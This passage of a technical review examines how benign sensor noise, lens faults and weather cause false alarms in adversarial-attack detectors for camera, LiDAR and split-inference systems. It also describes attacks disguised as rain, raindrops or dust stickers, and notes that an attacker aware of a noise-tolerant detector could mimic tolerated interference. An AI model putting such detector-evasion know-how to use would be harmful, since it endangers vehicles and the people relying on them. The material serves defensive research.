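A camera's image sensor is a grid of tiny light receivers. Each one produces an electrical charge proportional to the number of photons that hit it, as Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) explain in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*. Photons arrive at random, so the count varies even if the scene doesn't. If a receiver collects $N$ photons per frame on average, the standard deviation of the count is $\sqrt{N}$, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

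$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{N}} = \sqrt{N}$$

When a receiver collects 10,000 photons, the signal-to-noise ratio is 100 and the reading fluctuates by about 1%. After dark, the same receiver might collect only 100 photons, which lowers the ratio to 10 and raises the fluctuation to about 10%.

The camera amplifies the weak signal to make the picture bright enough to use. This amplifies the fluctuations equally, so the ratio of signal to fluctuation stays at 10 and the grain becomes visible. On a grey wall that should have a brightness of 128 on the scale from 0 to 255, pixels fluctuate by about 1.3 steps in daylight and about 13 in the dark, before any noise reduction. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change each pixel by up to 8 steps.

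Grain raises an autoencoder's reconstruction error because a short code can't store a random value for every pixel. If the autoencoder rebuilds the wall without the grain, the missing grain adds about $12.8^2 \approx 164$ per value to the squared error. An attack with a budget of 8/255 adds at most $8^2 = 64$ per value. Any threshold low enough to catch that attack in daylight would also flag the untouched wall at night.

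Grain can also raise scores that compare predictions, such as VisionGuard's, which measures how much JPEG compression changes the network's output. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested a classifier on photographs with heavy random noise. It labelled 57% of them correctly, but only 10% in a public collection of the same photographs with the same kind of noise, saved as JPEG files. A person can barely see the difference. Compression must therefore have changed the label of roughly half of the photographs or more. VisionGuard's compression may be milder, but noise this heavy would probably still cause many false alarms. The mild noise in Kantaros and colleagues' own test of VisionGuard did not cause many.

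### Faults in the camera

Ceccarelli and Secci listed how each part of a car's camera can fail and how each failure changes the picture. They simulated these failures on street photographs from KITTI and tested six published car-detection networks on the results. They measured success by average precision, which combines the share of cars a network finds with the share of its detections that really are cars. The table gives the range across the four networks that use a single camera.

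| Fault | Average over all variants | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86–89% | – |
| Dirt on the lens | 84–88% | 74–78% |
| Scratched or broken lens | 82–87% | 60–72% |
| Raindrops on the lens | 67–74% | 21–41% |

Dead pixels did even less harm than dirt. Up to 500 black pixels scattered over the picture, or a few black lines drawn across it, caused at worst a fall from 88% to 84%.

A detector may react much more strongly than these networks did. Ceccarelli and Secci also put 200 dead pixels into the 384-by-160-pixel camera images of a simulated self-driving car. If each dead pixel goes from mid-grey (128) to 0 in all three colours, the total squared change is $200 \times 3 \times 128^2$, or about 9.8 million. An attack that moves every value in the image by 8 steps produces $384 \times 160 \times 3 \times 8^2$, or about 11.8 million. An autoencoder that repaired both images completely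 would give them similar scores, although the fault affects only one pixel in 300. A distance in feature space would probably rise less for dead pixels, since the networks' outputs hardly changed.

Other faults affect the network's performance more than they affect the picture. When the camera's processor fails to correct the coloured fringes that a lens leaves around objects, a person sees slightly purple outlines. But in the milder of two simulated versions, the performance of the four single-camera networks fell to between 23% and 56%. Features that cause such a large drop probably lie far from the training data, so feature-space scores should rise.

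Blur is harder for a detector to flag. At a medium setting, none of the six networks exceeded 60% accuracy, though a person could still make out the cars. But blur leaves little fine detail for JPEG compression to discard, so a network may make the same wrong prediction before and after compression, which keeps VisionGuard's score low.

Sun glare leaves a row of coloured spots across the picture, and it lowered the single-camera networks' scores by 27 to 32 points. The spots have sharp edges that don't match any in the scene's depth, so they could also set off a detector that checks whether edges agree, like the one from Klingner and colleagues. Condensation leaves halos, and ice can cover the whole lens. Both severely affected all six networks when they covered much of the picture.

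Faults also vary in how long they last. Glare disappears when the car turns. Some cameras can find and correct dead pixels themselves, but dirt inside a lens may stay there, raising the anomaly score of every frame, until a specialist removes it.

All of these faults were simulated, mostly by laying a picture of the fault over a clean photograph, and the results depend on the picture used. The raindrop results come from only five such overlays.

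### Rain and fog in the picture

A raindrop on the lens is too close to be in focus, so it appears as a translucent, blurred patch with distorted scenery inside it. Falling drops, most of them only 1 or 2 millimetres across, move during the exposure and appear as bright streaks, as Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception*. Distant drops look like image noise. Streaks add fine detail and false edges, which raise reconstruction error and disrupt a comparison of edges. A drop on the lens removes detail from one area and may affect the features more than the edges.

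Fog follows a simple formula, which *FogDrive* (2026), a collection of synthetic driving data, applies to every pixel:

$$I(x) = J(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

Here $J(x)$ is the brightness that pixel $x$ would have in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, $d(x)$ is the distance to the object, and $\beta$ grows with the density of the fog. A fraction $t(x)$ of the object's light gets through, and light from the fog replaces the rest. In dense fog with a visibility of 50 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps 5% of its contrast, and a road sign 25 metres away keeps $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 22%.

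Fog makes a picture smoother, and smooth pictures are easy for an autoencoder to reconstruct. A foggy frame may therefore have a lower reconstruction error than a clear one, even when the sign is barely visible. The loss of contrast still changes the network's features, so a detector that measures distance in feature space is more likely to flag fog.

Bad weather often obscures only part of a camera frame. *RAF* (2026) sorts the 58 driving sequences of K-Radar, a dataset recorded in varied weather, by what the camera could see. The picture is clear in 21 of them, and in 9 snow, rain or fog hides every object. The other 28 contain pictures with both obscured and visible regions, and a single anomaly score for the whole frame doesn't identify which regions are still usable. K-Radar includes far more bad weather than ordinary driving does, so these proportions don't measure how often a car would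 meet such conditions.

### Weather in LiDAR scans

LiDAR measures distance by timing the echoes of laser pulses, which produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. A snowflake in the path of a pulse sends back an echo and so adds a point in mid-air. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) estimated that snow made up 9% of the points on average in scans from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, and 28% in the worst scan. The figures are estimates because Yang and Bos identified the snow with a filter that selects isolated points with faint echoes.

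All five networks that Yang and Bos tested found cars more accurately in heavier snowfall. Falling snow did some harm, since deleting the snow points improved average precision by 6.7% on average. But the cars in the snowier scans also had more laser points on them. Yang and Bos suggest that a layer of snow makes a car slightly larger and scatters laser light in all directions, while bare paint reflects much of it away like a mirror. Some nearby snowflakes may also count as part of the car.

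A scan with 28% false points differs greatly from a clear-weather one, and most anomaly scores would presumably rise. If the network finds cars better in such scans, an anomaly detector that rejects them discards some of the network's best inputs. The result covers only cars, however, and Yang and Bos leave open whether snow helps or hurts with smaller targets such as pedestrians. They also note that Sun and colleagues found drops of up to 50% in heavy snow, but object that this work combined data from different sensors.

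Fog affects LiDAR differently, by reflecting light back from close to the sensor and shortening its range. *Fog-FWL* (2026) provides 7,527 real scans taken in artificial fog, which record the full signal of returning light over time. A conventional LiDAR keeps only the peaks in that signal, and in dense fog this discards most of the echoes from objects. The resulting point cloud has too many points near the car and too few further away.

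Darabi, Tayebati and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly various benign causes raise an anomaly score. In their system, *STARNet*, a network computes features from a LiDAR scan, and an autoencoder estimates how probable those features are. STARNet then adjusts the autoencoder to fit that one scan and measures how much the probability improves. An ordinary scan gains little because the autoencoder already fits it. They compared this improvement, which they call the likelihood regret, with the plain probability. In the AUROC values below, scans with simulated faults or weather take the place of attacks.

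| Cause | Likelihood regret | Plain probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Snow | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Rain | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Motion blur | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Missing laser beams | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Incomplete echoes | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Interference between sensors | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Crosstalk between neighbouring pixels | 0.97 | 0.31 |

Darabi and colleagues want to find untrustworthy sensor data whatever the cause, so for them a high value is a success. If someone used the same score to look for attacks, every high value in the middle column would mean false alarms. The values in the last column are all below 0.5, so damaged scans tended to rank as more normal than clean ones by the plain probability. Switching to the plain probability would remove many of those false alarms, but attacked scans may also rank as normal.

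### Lost positions and corrupted transmissions

The radio signals used for satellite positioning can't pass through rock and concrete, so a car in a tunnel has to estimate its movement from its wheels and from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Darabi and colleagues note that inertial sensors can drift over time or when the temperature changes suddenly.

Suppose a car's estimate of its position is 20 metres off by the end of a long tunnel, where the receiver picks up the satellites again and reports the true position. A detector for this kind of sensor typically scores the residual, the difference between the sensor's reading and the prediction of a model of the physical system. The residual jumps by 20 metres even though the receiver is working perfectly. An attacker who jams the satellite signals also makes the position disappear, as the tunnel did, and one who broadcasts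 false signals can make it jump.

Electrical interference can flip bits on the way from a sensor to the processor. Flipping the lowest bit of an 8-bit brightness value changes it by 1, and flipping the highest changes it by 128. These flips produce impulse noise, which is scattered pixels that are much too bright or too dark. If the camera compresses its pictures before sending them, one flipped bit can garble a whole block or row.

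Isolated bad pixels that appear in new places in every frame raise reconstruction error, as dead pixels do. They can also raise the score in feature squeezing, because smoothing the picture removes them easily. If they had changed the label, smoothing changes it back, as it does with an attack.

### Why errors in noise mean errors nearby

Ford and colleagues argue that a classifier's errors on benign noise are linked to its vulnerability to attack. They show that if a classifier makes even occasional mistakes on randomly noisy copies of a picture, it usually also misclassifies some pictures very close to the original, which an attacker can find.

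Take a picture $x_0$ and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value. Let $\mu$ be the share of the noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong labels is flat and lies at a distance $d$ from $x_0$. Noise causes an error only if it moves the picture by more than $d$ in the one direction that leads straight to the boundary. The movement in any single direction has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, so $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

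$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If $\sigma = 0.1$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and the error rate is 1%, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about $-2.33$ and the nearest error is about 0.23 away.

The noise is much longer than the distance to the nearest error. In a picture made of $n$ numbers, its typical length is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so with $\sigma = 0.1$ the length is about 39, and the nearest error is roughly 170 times closer to the original picture than a typical noisy copy is. Random noise is spread over 150,528 directions and hardly any of it points at the boundary, whereas an attacker can put the whole change into the direction that reaches it. Spread evenly over the picture, the attacker's change moves each value by 0.15 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, while the noise moves a typical value by about 25.

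The calculation assumes a flat boundary and noise that doesn't change the correct label. It also assumes that the noise is Gaussian, equally strong in every value, and independent from one value to the next. Raindrops and fog don't fit this description at all. Grain from low light roughly fits it, although its strength varies with the brightness of each pixel.

Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula by experiment. For pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they measured how strong the noise had to be to cause a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with an attack algorithm. For most pictures, the distance to the error they found was close to the prediction. In one example, a classifier mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda for a miniature poodle at $\sigma = 0.08$. The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and an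 attack found one at 0.189. When the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found an error at only 0.024. The formula is therefore a rough guide to how near the errors are, and some may be much nearer.

Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to show that at least half of the *noisy* copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, whatever shape the boundary has. This matters for a camera in the dark because the frame the attacker starts from is already noisy.

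Noisy and attacked pictures are easy to tell apart by the size of the change, which has length 39 in the noisy picture and 0.23 in the attacked one. But an anomaly score that grows with the size of the change will be far higher for the noisy picture, even though the classifier labels 99% of such noisy pictures correctly.

If noise and attacks cause mistakes for the same reason, training a network against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues found that this mostly holds. Adversarial training improved accuracy in random noise, and training on noisy pictures made networks moderately harder to attack. They also tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy in noise.

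The link is weaker for other kinds of damage. The table shows how training with Gaussian noise changed the accuracy of Ford and colleagues' ImageNet classifier, averaged over five strengths of each kind of damage.

| Damage to the picture | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Photon noise | 38.7% | 67.5% |
| Impulse noise | 38.0% | 66.4% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Low contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

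Training with one kind of noise helped a great deal with two other kinds but made the network worse in fog. Adversarial training similarly reduced accuracy from about 85% to 55% on CIFAR-10 pictures with a severe loss of contrast. So the argument applies well to darkness and transmission errors, but has little bearing on fog.

### Attacks built to look like weather or dirt

Attackers can also design changes that a person would mistake for rain or dust. Most of the evidence for such attacks comes from altering stored photographs with software.

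Zhai and colleagues built a program that adds rain streaks to a picture and adjusts their density, direction and brightness to mislead a particular network, within limits set so that the rain looks natural. This adversarial rain misled the target classifier in 98.6% of cases, compared with 45.5% for ordinary simulated rain covering the same area. When the same pictures were shown to three other classifiers, adversarial rain misled them in 50% to 63% of cases and ordinary rain in 42% to 44%. Most of the advantage of adversarial rain therefore depended on access to the target network. On the KITTI driving dataset, it reduced the mean average precision of the network it was designed to mislead from 74.6% to 5.6%.

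In a survey, 30 people rated the adversarial rain about as realistic as rain from a detailed physical simulation. An anomaly score that mainly reflects how much of the picture the rain covers would not separate the two kinds of rain well either, because Zhai and colleagues matched them on coverage. A threshold high enough to let ordinary rain through would then also let through much of the adversarial rain.

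*AdvRain*, the raindrop attack mentioned earlier, uses a pattern of drops meant to be printed on a translucent sticker and placed on the lens. All the published results come from drops simulated on stored pictures. In one comparison, drops in random positions lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points, while the same kind of drops in chosen positions lowered it by 60. The position of the drops can therefore matter far more than their appearance. The random drops were a stand-in for natural rain, so the comparison doesn't show how the attack differs from real rain on a real lens.

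These drops also avoid a common sign of tampering. Many attacks with printed patches draw the network's attention to the patch, so a standard method for showing which parts of a picture influenced the label will highlight it. In the examples that *AdvRain* gives, the drops kept the network from using important features of the object, and no suspicious region stood out. *AdvRain* warns that a real sticker might work less well if the camera or lighting changes, or if the sticker is slightly out of place.

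There is less evidence from physical cameras. To test their attack outside the computer, Zhai and colleagues sprinkled water from a watering can in front of a camera and used an electric fan to set the angle of the drops. The water misled an object-detection network, but they show this only as an illustration and give no success rate. Unlike their program, they also couldn't control the brightness and texture of the streaks. Liu and colleagues sprayed real water on glass too, but the drops were random and not designed to mislead the classifier.

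*Adversarial camera stickers* provides the most direct demonstration. The researchers printed the dots for two attacks, stuck them on a real camera, and filmed each target object for 1,000 frames from different angles and distances. The stickers could mislead the classifier under these changing conditions, which the simulated attacks didn't face. The dots are visible in the picture, but according to the paper, most people would probably dismiss them as dust on the camera. A detector might well flag such frames, but an owner who has seen the same warning for real dust may ignore it and leave the sticker in place.

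## False alarms measured on benign noise

Engineers usually set a detector's threshold using clean data alone, because they can't know what future attacks will look like. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which proposes a detector for models that take both pictures and text, describes the procedure. The engineer scores a set of clean pictures, picks a target false-alarm rate $a$, such as 2%, and sets the threshold $\tau$ at the score that only a share $a$ of those pictures exceed:

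$$\tau = \mathrm{Quantile}_{1-a}\{s(x) : x \text{ clean}\}$$

According to the paper, this keeps the detector's false alarm rate on clean inputs at or below $a$. But that holds only if future inputs resemble the clean pictures, and noise can push many more legitimate inputs over the threshold.

### Features sent over a noisy link

Yousefi and Debroy (2026) measured this effect directly in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*. They studied devices, such as small cameras, that lack the power to run a whole neural network. Each device computes the first layers and sends the resulting features over a wireless link to a server, which computes the rest. Interference can corrupt the features in transit, and an attacker on the link can replace them.

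The main experiments used VGG19, trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 categories. The device sent the output of layer 20, which has 14 × 14 × 512 (about 100,000) numbers.

Interference comes in bursts, so the simulated noise leaves most of these numbers alone and changes a few, sometimes by a lot. Each change $n$ comes from a symmetric alpha-stable distribution, which has the characteristic function

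$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{iun}\big] = e^{-\kappa|u|^{\alpha}}$$

Here $\kappa$ sets the scale, and $\alpha$, which is at most 2, sets how common extreme values are. With $\alpha = 2$ the noise is Gaussian, and a change of six standard deviations is over a million times rarer than one of three. With a smaller $\alpha$, the chance of a change larger than $t$ falls only in proportion to $t^{-\alpha}$ when $t$ is large. At $\alpha = 1.4$, doubling the size of a large change makes it just 2.6 times rarer.

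Yousefi and Debroy defined four levels of noise and measured how much accuracy VGG19 lost at each, using 10,000 test pictures.

| Noise level | $\alpha$ | $\kappa$ | Chance of corruption per number | Share of inputs with noise | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1.8 | 0.01 | 0.5% | 15% | 0.00 |
| Moderate | 1.6 | 0.02 | 1% | 30% | −0.16 |
| Severe | 1.4 | 0.08 | 10% | 30% | −0.57 |
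| Extreme | 1.2 | 0.12 | 15% | 50% | −8.29 |

Even severe noise lowered the classifier's accuracy across all inputs by only 0.57 percentage points. Because 70% of the inputs had no noise, the drop on the noisy ones was about 1.9 points, which is still small. At the extreme noise level, accuracy on the noisy inputs fell by about 17 points.

The detector is an autoencoder trained to reconstruct clean features. It scores each input by its reconstruction error and its latent shift, which is how far the autoencoder's short code for the input lies from the codes expected of benign features. A rule then flags any input whose pair of scores falls outside a fixed radius.

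| | Clean link | Noisy link |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 94.5% | 95.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.4% | 30.1% |

The detector caught attacks about as well as before, but it now flagged nearly a third of the legitimate inputs. Yousefi and Debroy also tried a second rule for drawing the boundary, but its published results are contradictory. The results for a clean link include both a precision of 100%, which means no false alarms, and a false-alarm rate of 88%.

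They don't state which noise level this test used. There is a clue, though. At both the moderate and the severe level, 30% of inputs carry noise. If the detector flagged every noisy legitimate input and 0.4% of the others, the false-alarm rate would be

$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.004 = 30.3\%$$

This is almost exactly the measured rate. That could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the detector flagged nearly every legitimate input with any noise, and a device with constant interference would have a false-alarm rate near 100%. The classifier would have lost at most a couple of points of accuracy on the same inputs.

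### A detector that allows for the noise

Yousefi and Debroy's remedy relies on the fact that the noise hits only a few numbers. It compares each number $h_i$ in the feature vector with its reconstruction $\hat{h}_i$, takes the absolute difference $R_i = |h_i - \hat{h}_i|$, and computes two extra scores from these differences. One is their median. The other is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures their spread:

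$$\mathrm{MAD} = \mathrm{median}_i\,\big|R_i - \mathrm{median}(R)\big|$$

A few huge values hardly affect either score, while they can dominate a sum of squares such as the reconstruction error. Suppose a feature vector has just nine numbers (these are invented):

| Input | Differences | Sum of squares | Median | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 93 | 3 | 1 |
| Noisy | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 40 | 1,668 | 3 | 1 |
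| Attacked | 4, 8, 8, 12, 12, 12, 16, 16, 20 | 1,488 | 12 | 4 |

The reconstruction error can't tell the noisy input from the attacked one, but the median and MAD can.

The attack in this study changes every number in the features. The attacker trains an autoencoder on intercepted features, blends the code of a real input with the code of a target, and sends the decoded blend to the server. A strength $\nu$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the target goes into the blend. The attack is so crude that even with $\nu = 0$, when the attacker only passes the features through the autoencoder, it succeeded 83% of the time at an early layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier.

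The final detector feeds all four scores to a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around benign examples, including noisy ones. The table gives results for VGG19 at $\nu = 0.8$, a value Yousefi and Debroy treat as representative of strong attacks.

| Noise level | AUROC without the new scores | AUROC with them | Detection rate with them | False-alarm rate with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
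| Moderate | 0.443 | 0.815 | about 100% | about 31% |
| Severe | 0.314 | 0.555 | about 92% | about 46% |
| Extreme | 0.434 | 0.465 | about 87% | about 78% |

The last two columns are arithmetic from other published figures. If $\pi$ is the share of test inputs that are adversarial, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi D + (1-\pi)(1-F), \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}(D + 1 - F)$$

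$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi D}{\pi D + \pi + (1-\pi)F}$$

The paper gives all three left-hand sides. They are consistent with each other if $\pi$ is about 52%, but the paper's description of the test set implies 30%.

By the same arithmetic, the detector without the new scores had a false-alarm rate of about 4% or less at every level, but it caught at most 6% of the attacks. Yousefi and Debroy also note that its false-alarm rate is low because it misses attacks. So at this attack strength, adding the new scores made the detector sensitive to attacks again but did not make it tolerant of noise.

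At $\nu = 0.6$ and moderate noise, the remedy looks much better, with a detection rate of about 80% and a false-alarm rate of about 4%. But attack strength doesn't affect legitimate inputs, so a fixed detector should have roughly the same false-alarm rate in both tests. The boundary presumably moved between them, and it's unclear which rate a user should expect.

The detector's performance also depends heavily on the layer at which the device stops. In severe noise, its AUROC for VGG19 was at least 0.99 at layers 12, 16 and 18, but 0.555 at layer 20. Yousefi and Debroy explain that attacks on deeper layers produce features that look more like benign ones. The pattern didn't hold for MobileNet, a network designed for phones. In extreme noise, the detector's AUROC was 0.619 at layer 20, but 0.943 and 0.914 at layers 40 and 50.

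The median fails in extreme noise even though it should withstand the corruption of nearly half the numbers and the noise hits only 15%. This is probably because the autoencoder computes its code from all the numbers together. Large errors in some of them distort the code, and the decoder then rebuilds the intact numbers wrongly too.

The remedy also depends on knowing what kind of noise to expect. Grain from low light affects every pixel, so it would tend to raise the median much as an attack does. The attacker in these tests had no access to the detector. An attacker who knew about it could try making large changes to a small share of the numbers, which would look like interference.

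### False alarms rise with compression

*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) shows how the false-alarm rate varies with the strength of a benign change. The study concerns attackers who alter AI-generated pictures to get past programs that recognise them. Its detector modifies each picture in controlled ways and looks for unusual patterns in how several of these programs respond.

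The detector had an AUROC of 0.981 and flagged fewer than 0.5% of clean generated images. The researchers then ran it on a larger test set of 24,404 images, grouped by estimated JPEG quality. The false-alarm rate rose steadily with heavier compression, from 6.7% for images with a quality of at least 90 to 87.2% for those below 50.

The quality figures are estimates, and low-quality images may differ from the others in more than compression. Still, it would be hard to predict an 87% false-alarm rate from a test on clean images that found a rate below 0.5%.

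### Studies that report tolerance

Four other papers report that their detectors handle noise well. *Feature-Filter* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compares a picture's label with the label of a filtered copy. *Discerning the Chaos* (Jain, Roy and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to tell attacks from unintentional noise. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) looks for adversarial patches in noisy pictures, and *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector that has a mathematical guarantee under certain assumptions.

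| Study | Noises with published results | Strength | Inputs that the noise caused the model to misclassify | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues | Gaussian, Poisson, salt-and-pepper | Not given | Left out | No |
| Jain and colleagues | Gaussian, salt-and-pepper, speckle | Not given in the main text | Apparently kept | No |
| Kumar and Agarwal | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Severity 2 | Apparently kept | No |
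| Kaul and colleagues | Gaussian | Not given | Not stated | Yes, but not in noise |

All of these noises are random changes to individual pixels. Poisson noise and shot noise are two names for the photon noise seen in low light, salt-and-pepper noise is a form of impulse noise, and speckle is random noise that grows with a pixel's brightness. None of the four studies reports a false-alarm rate for rain, snow or fog.

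Feature-Filter removes the highest frequencies from a picture, which people hardly notice, and flags the picture if this changes the classifier's label. When it kept the lowest 70% of frequencies in each direction, it caught all 50 attacks on ImageNet and flagged 2% of clean pictures. In the noise test at the same setting, the published accuracy was 77.7% for Gaussian noise, 78.4% for Poisson noise and 71.8% for salt-and-pepper noise. If accuracy here means the share of noisy pictures that the detector passed, the false-alarm rate was between 22% and 28%, more than ten times the rate on clean pictures.

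Liu, Zhao and colleagues instead emphasise a more lenient measure that considers the classifier's five most likely labels. Accuracy by that measure was 88% to 93%, but they give no detection rate for a detector that uses it. They also left out noise that changed the classifier's label, much as Kantaros and colleagues did when they tested VisionGuard. With mild filtering, the five-label accuracy was 93% to 95%, close to the classifier's ordinary 93.7%, so the table may only record how often the classifier named the object correctly, in which case it contains no false-alarm rates.

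Kaul and colleagues' detector rounds each pixel value to a nearby prime number, and a secret key determines whether it rounds up or down. It then checks whether the picture's nearest neighbours among the rounded pictures are consistent with its neighbours in the network's feature space. To test benign changes, they used CIFAR-C, a public collection of pictures damaged in many ways, including blur, snow, frost, fog and compression. But they publish results only for Gaussian noise, where accuracy was 96.4% and AUROC was 0.99. The precision of 97% and recall of 96% imply a false-alarm rate of about 3% if half the inputs were adversarial.

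Kaul and colleagues conclude from this that the method doesn't mistake natural corruptions for attacks. Their main results give a reason to doubt that. They list Gaussian blur among the attacks, and the detector flagged 73% of the blurred pictures. If this was ordinary blur, the detector could have a 73% false-alarm rate on pictures from a camera that is slightly out of focus. Kaul and colleagues consider 73% a low detection rate, because they wanted the detector to catch blur.

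They tested an adaptive attacker who knew the detector's design but not its secret key, and detection fell to between 84% and 90%. They ran this test without noise.

Jain and colleagues addressed the confusion between noise and attack most directly. Their training set contained five versions of each picture: the original, two attacked copies and two noisy ones. Training pulled the network's features for each version towards its own centre and away from the others. The network then sorted new pictures into "original", "attacked" and "unintentional noise".

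On a large collection of celebrity photographs, Jain and colleagues' detector correctly sorted 91.3% of pictures with Gaussian noise, 99.6% with salt-and-pepper noise, and 94.3% with speckle noise, which it had not seen in training. It also correctly sorted at least 99.5% of attacked pictures. These are the best results of the four studies, but Jain and colleagues don't report which groups the wrongly sorted pictures went into. The other 8.7% of pictures with Gaussian noise may have been sorted as "original", which would be harmless, or as "attacked", so the false-alarm rate for Gaussian noise could be anything from zero to 8.7%.

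The noise was also fairly weak, since the protected gender classifier still labeled 97.8% of the images with Gaussian noise correctly. Speckle is statistically close to the Gaussian noise in the training set, so it is a mild test of how the network handles unfamiliar noise. A network trained on these groups has no group for raindrops or fog.

A simpler version of the same detector only distinguishes altered pictures from unaltered ones. On two other collections of faces, it flagged 80% and 90% of the pictures containing Gaussian noise. Jain and colleagues count these detections as successes, but they would be false alarms in a system that rejected every flagged picture as an attack.

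Kumar and Agarwal used printed-style patches, which are closer to the stickers on road signs. They trained simple classifiers on clean and patched pictures without noise, then tested them with noise added to both kinds. With patches seen in training, noise lowered accuracy on ImageNet only from 97.9% to 94.9%. With unfamiliar patches, accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 71%.

Accuracy combines false alarms with missed attacks, so with equal numbers of clean and patched pictures, an accuracy of 94.9% could mean a false-alarm rate anywhere from zero to about 10%. Kumar and Agarwal also tried adding random noise to the training pictures, but it didn't help. Accuracy on unfamiliar patches in unfamiliar noise was 79.8%, compared with 80% for the best detector trained without noise.

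Noise also raised the patches' success rate against ResNet-18, a standard classifier, from 46% on ordinary pictures to about 78% on noisy ones. Someone who raises the threshold in noisy conditions to avoid false alarms may therefore be doing so when attacks work best.

### When corrupted pictures count as normal

Researchers who study out-of-distribution data have had to decide whether a detector should flag a corrupted picture of a familiar object. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard benchmark, includes "full-spectrum" tests that count such a picture as normal, because a classifier ought to recognise a dog even in a blurry photograph.

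*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compares this with two other rules. Some earlier work counted every corrupted picture as out of distribution, so flagging one was a success. The other rule, failure detection, counts a corrupted picture as normal only if the classifier labels it correctly, because rejecting a picture the classifier would mislabel doesn't reduce its accuracy.

The choice of rule can greatly change the result. In a hypothetical example, a detector flags 300 of 1,000 noisy frames, and the network misreads 200 of the 1,000, including 150 of the flagged ones.

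| Rule | False alarms | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every noisy frame is abnormal | none | no legitimate frames to count |
| Every noisy frame is normal | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |
| Only correctly read frames are normal | 150 of 800 | 19% |

The second rule is the one that applies to detectors of attacks. Feature-Filter's noise test used something close to the third.

*ImageNet-OOD* also ran a range of out-of-distribution detectors on ImageNet-C, which contains damaged copies of ImageNet photographs but no attacks, and all of them reacted to the damage. These detectors look for unfamiliar data rather than attacks, but scores such as the Mahalanobis distance are used for both, so an attack detector that uses one is likely to react to the damage too.

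### What a fair test would contain

In a fair test, the tester would set the threshold on clean data and keep it fixed while increasing the noise in steps, publishing the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the classifier's accuracy at each step. A false-alarm rate of 30% is harder to accept when the classifier can still classify the inputs correctly than when it can't. If only some of the inputs are noisy, the tester should report the false-alarm rate for those separately, since an average over all inputs could hide the fact that the detector flags every noisy one.

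The benign noise should include noise that changes a few pixels, noise that changes all of them, and noise that removes detail, such as blur and fog. Real recordings are better than simulations where they exist. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes an attack detector that was trained only on simulated data and flagged some real, clean data as adversarial.

Inputs that the classifier gets wrong because of noise should stay in the test, and their false-alarm rate should be reported separately. The test also needs enough inputs to measure a low rate. With some settings, Feature-Filter flagged none of the clean ImageNet pictures, but there were apparently only 50, and a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 5.8% would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs with no false alarms, and many more if they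 are consecutive video frames, which aren't independent.

Finally, a study should test attacks in the same noise and at the same threshold, with an attacker who knows how the detector allows for noise and tries to imitate the kind it tolerates. None of the studies above did this.

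## Telling a sensor fault from an attack

An operator can't tell from an alarm why a reading is unusual, but the right response depends on the cause. If the cause is a loose wire or a patch of fog, the operator can repair the sensor or wait, and then trust it again. If the cause is an attack, the operator has to stop relying on that source, because waiting gives the attacker more time and a replacement sensor may be just as exposed.

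Much of the research on this problem concerns industrial plants. Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020) report in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (industrial control systems) that a plant usually keeps running while its staff deal with a fault, and switches to spare parts or a redundant line if the fault is serious. A suspected cyberattack can shut the plant down for hours. Of the 19 plant engineers, security experts and researchers interviewed for the paper, 18 had not adopted any way of telling faults from attacks, or had not come across one that was even nearly robust. The sample is small, but in a test network of water pipes, a statistical detector also failed to distinguish a leak caused by an attacker from a similar leak caused by a fault.

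### Residuals and two standard tests

Control engineers usually have a mathematical model that predicts each sensor reading from earlier readings and from the commands sent to motors and valves. The residual, mentioned earlier, is the reading $y_k$ at time $k$ minus the prediction $\hat{y}_k$:

$$r_k = y_k - \hat{y}_k$$

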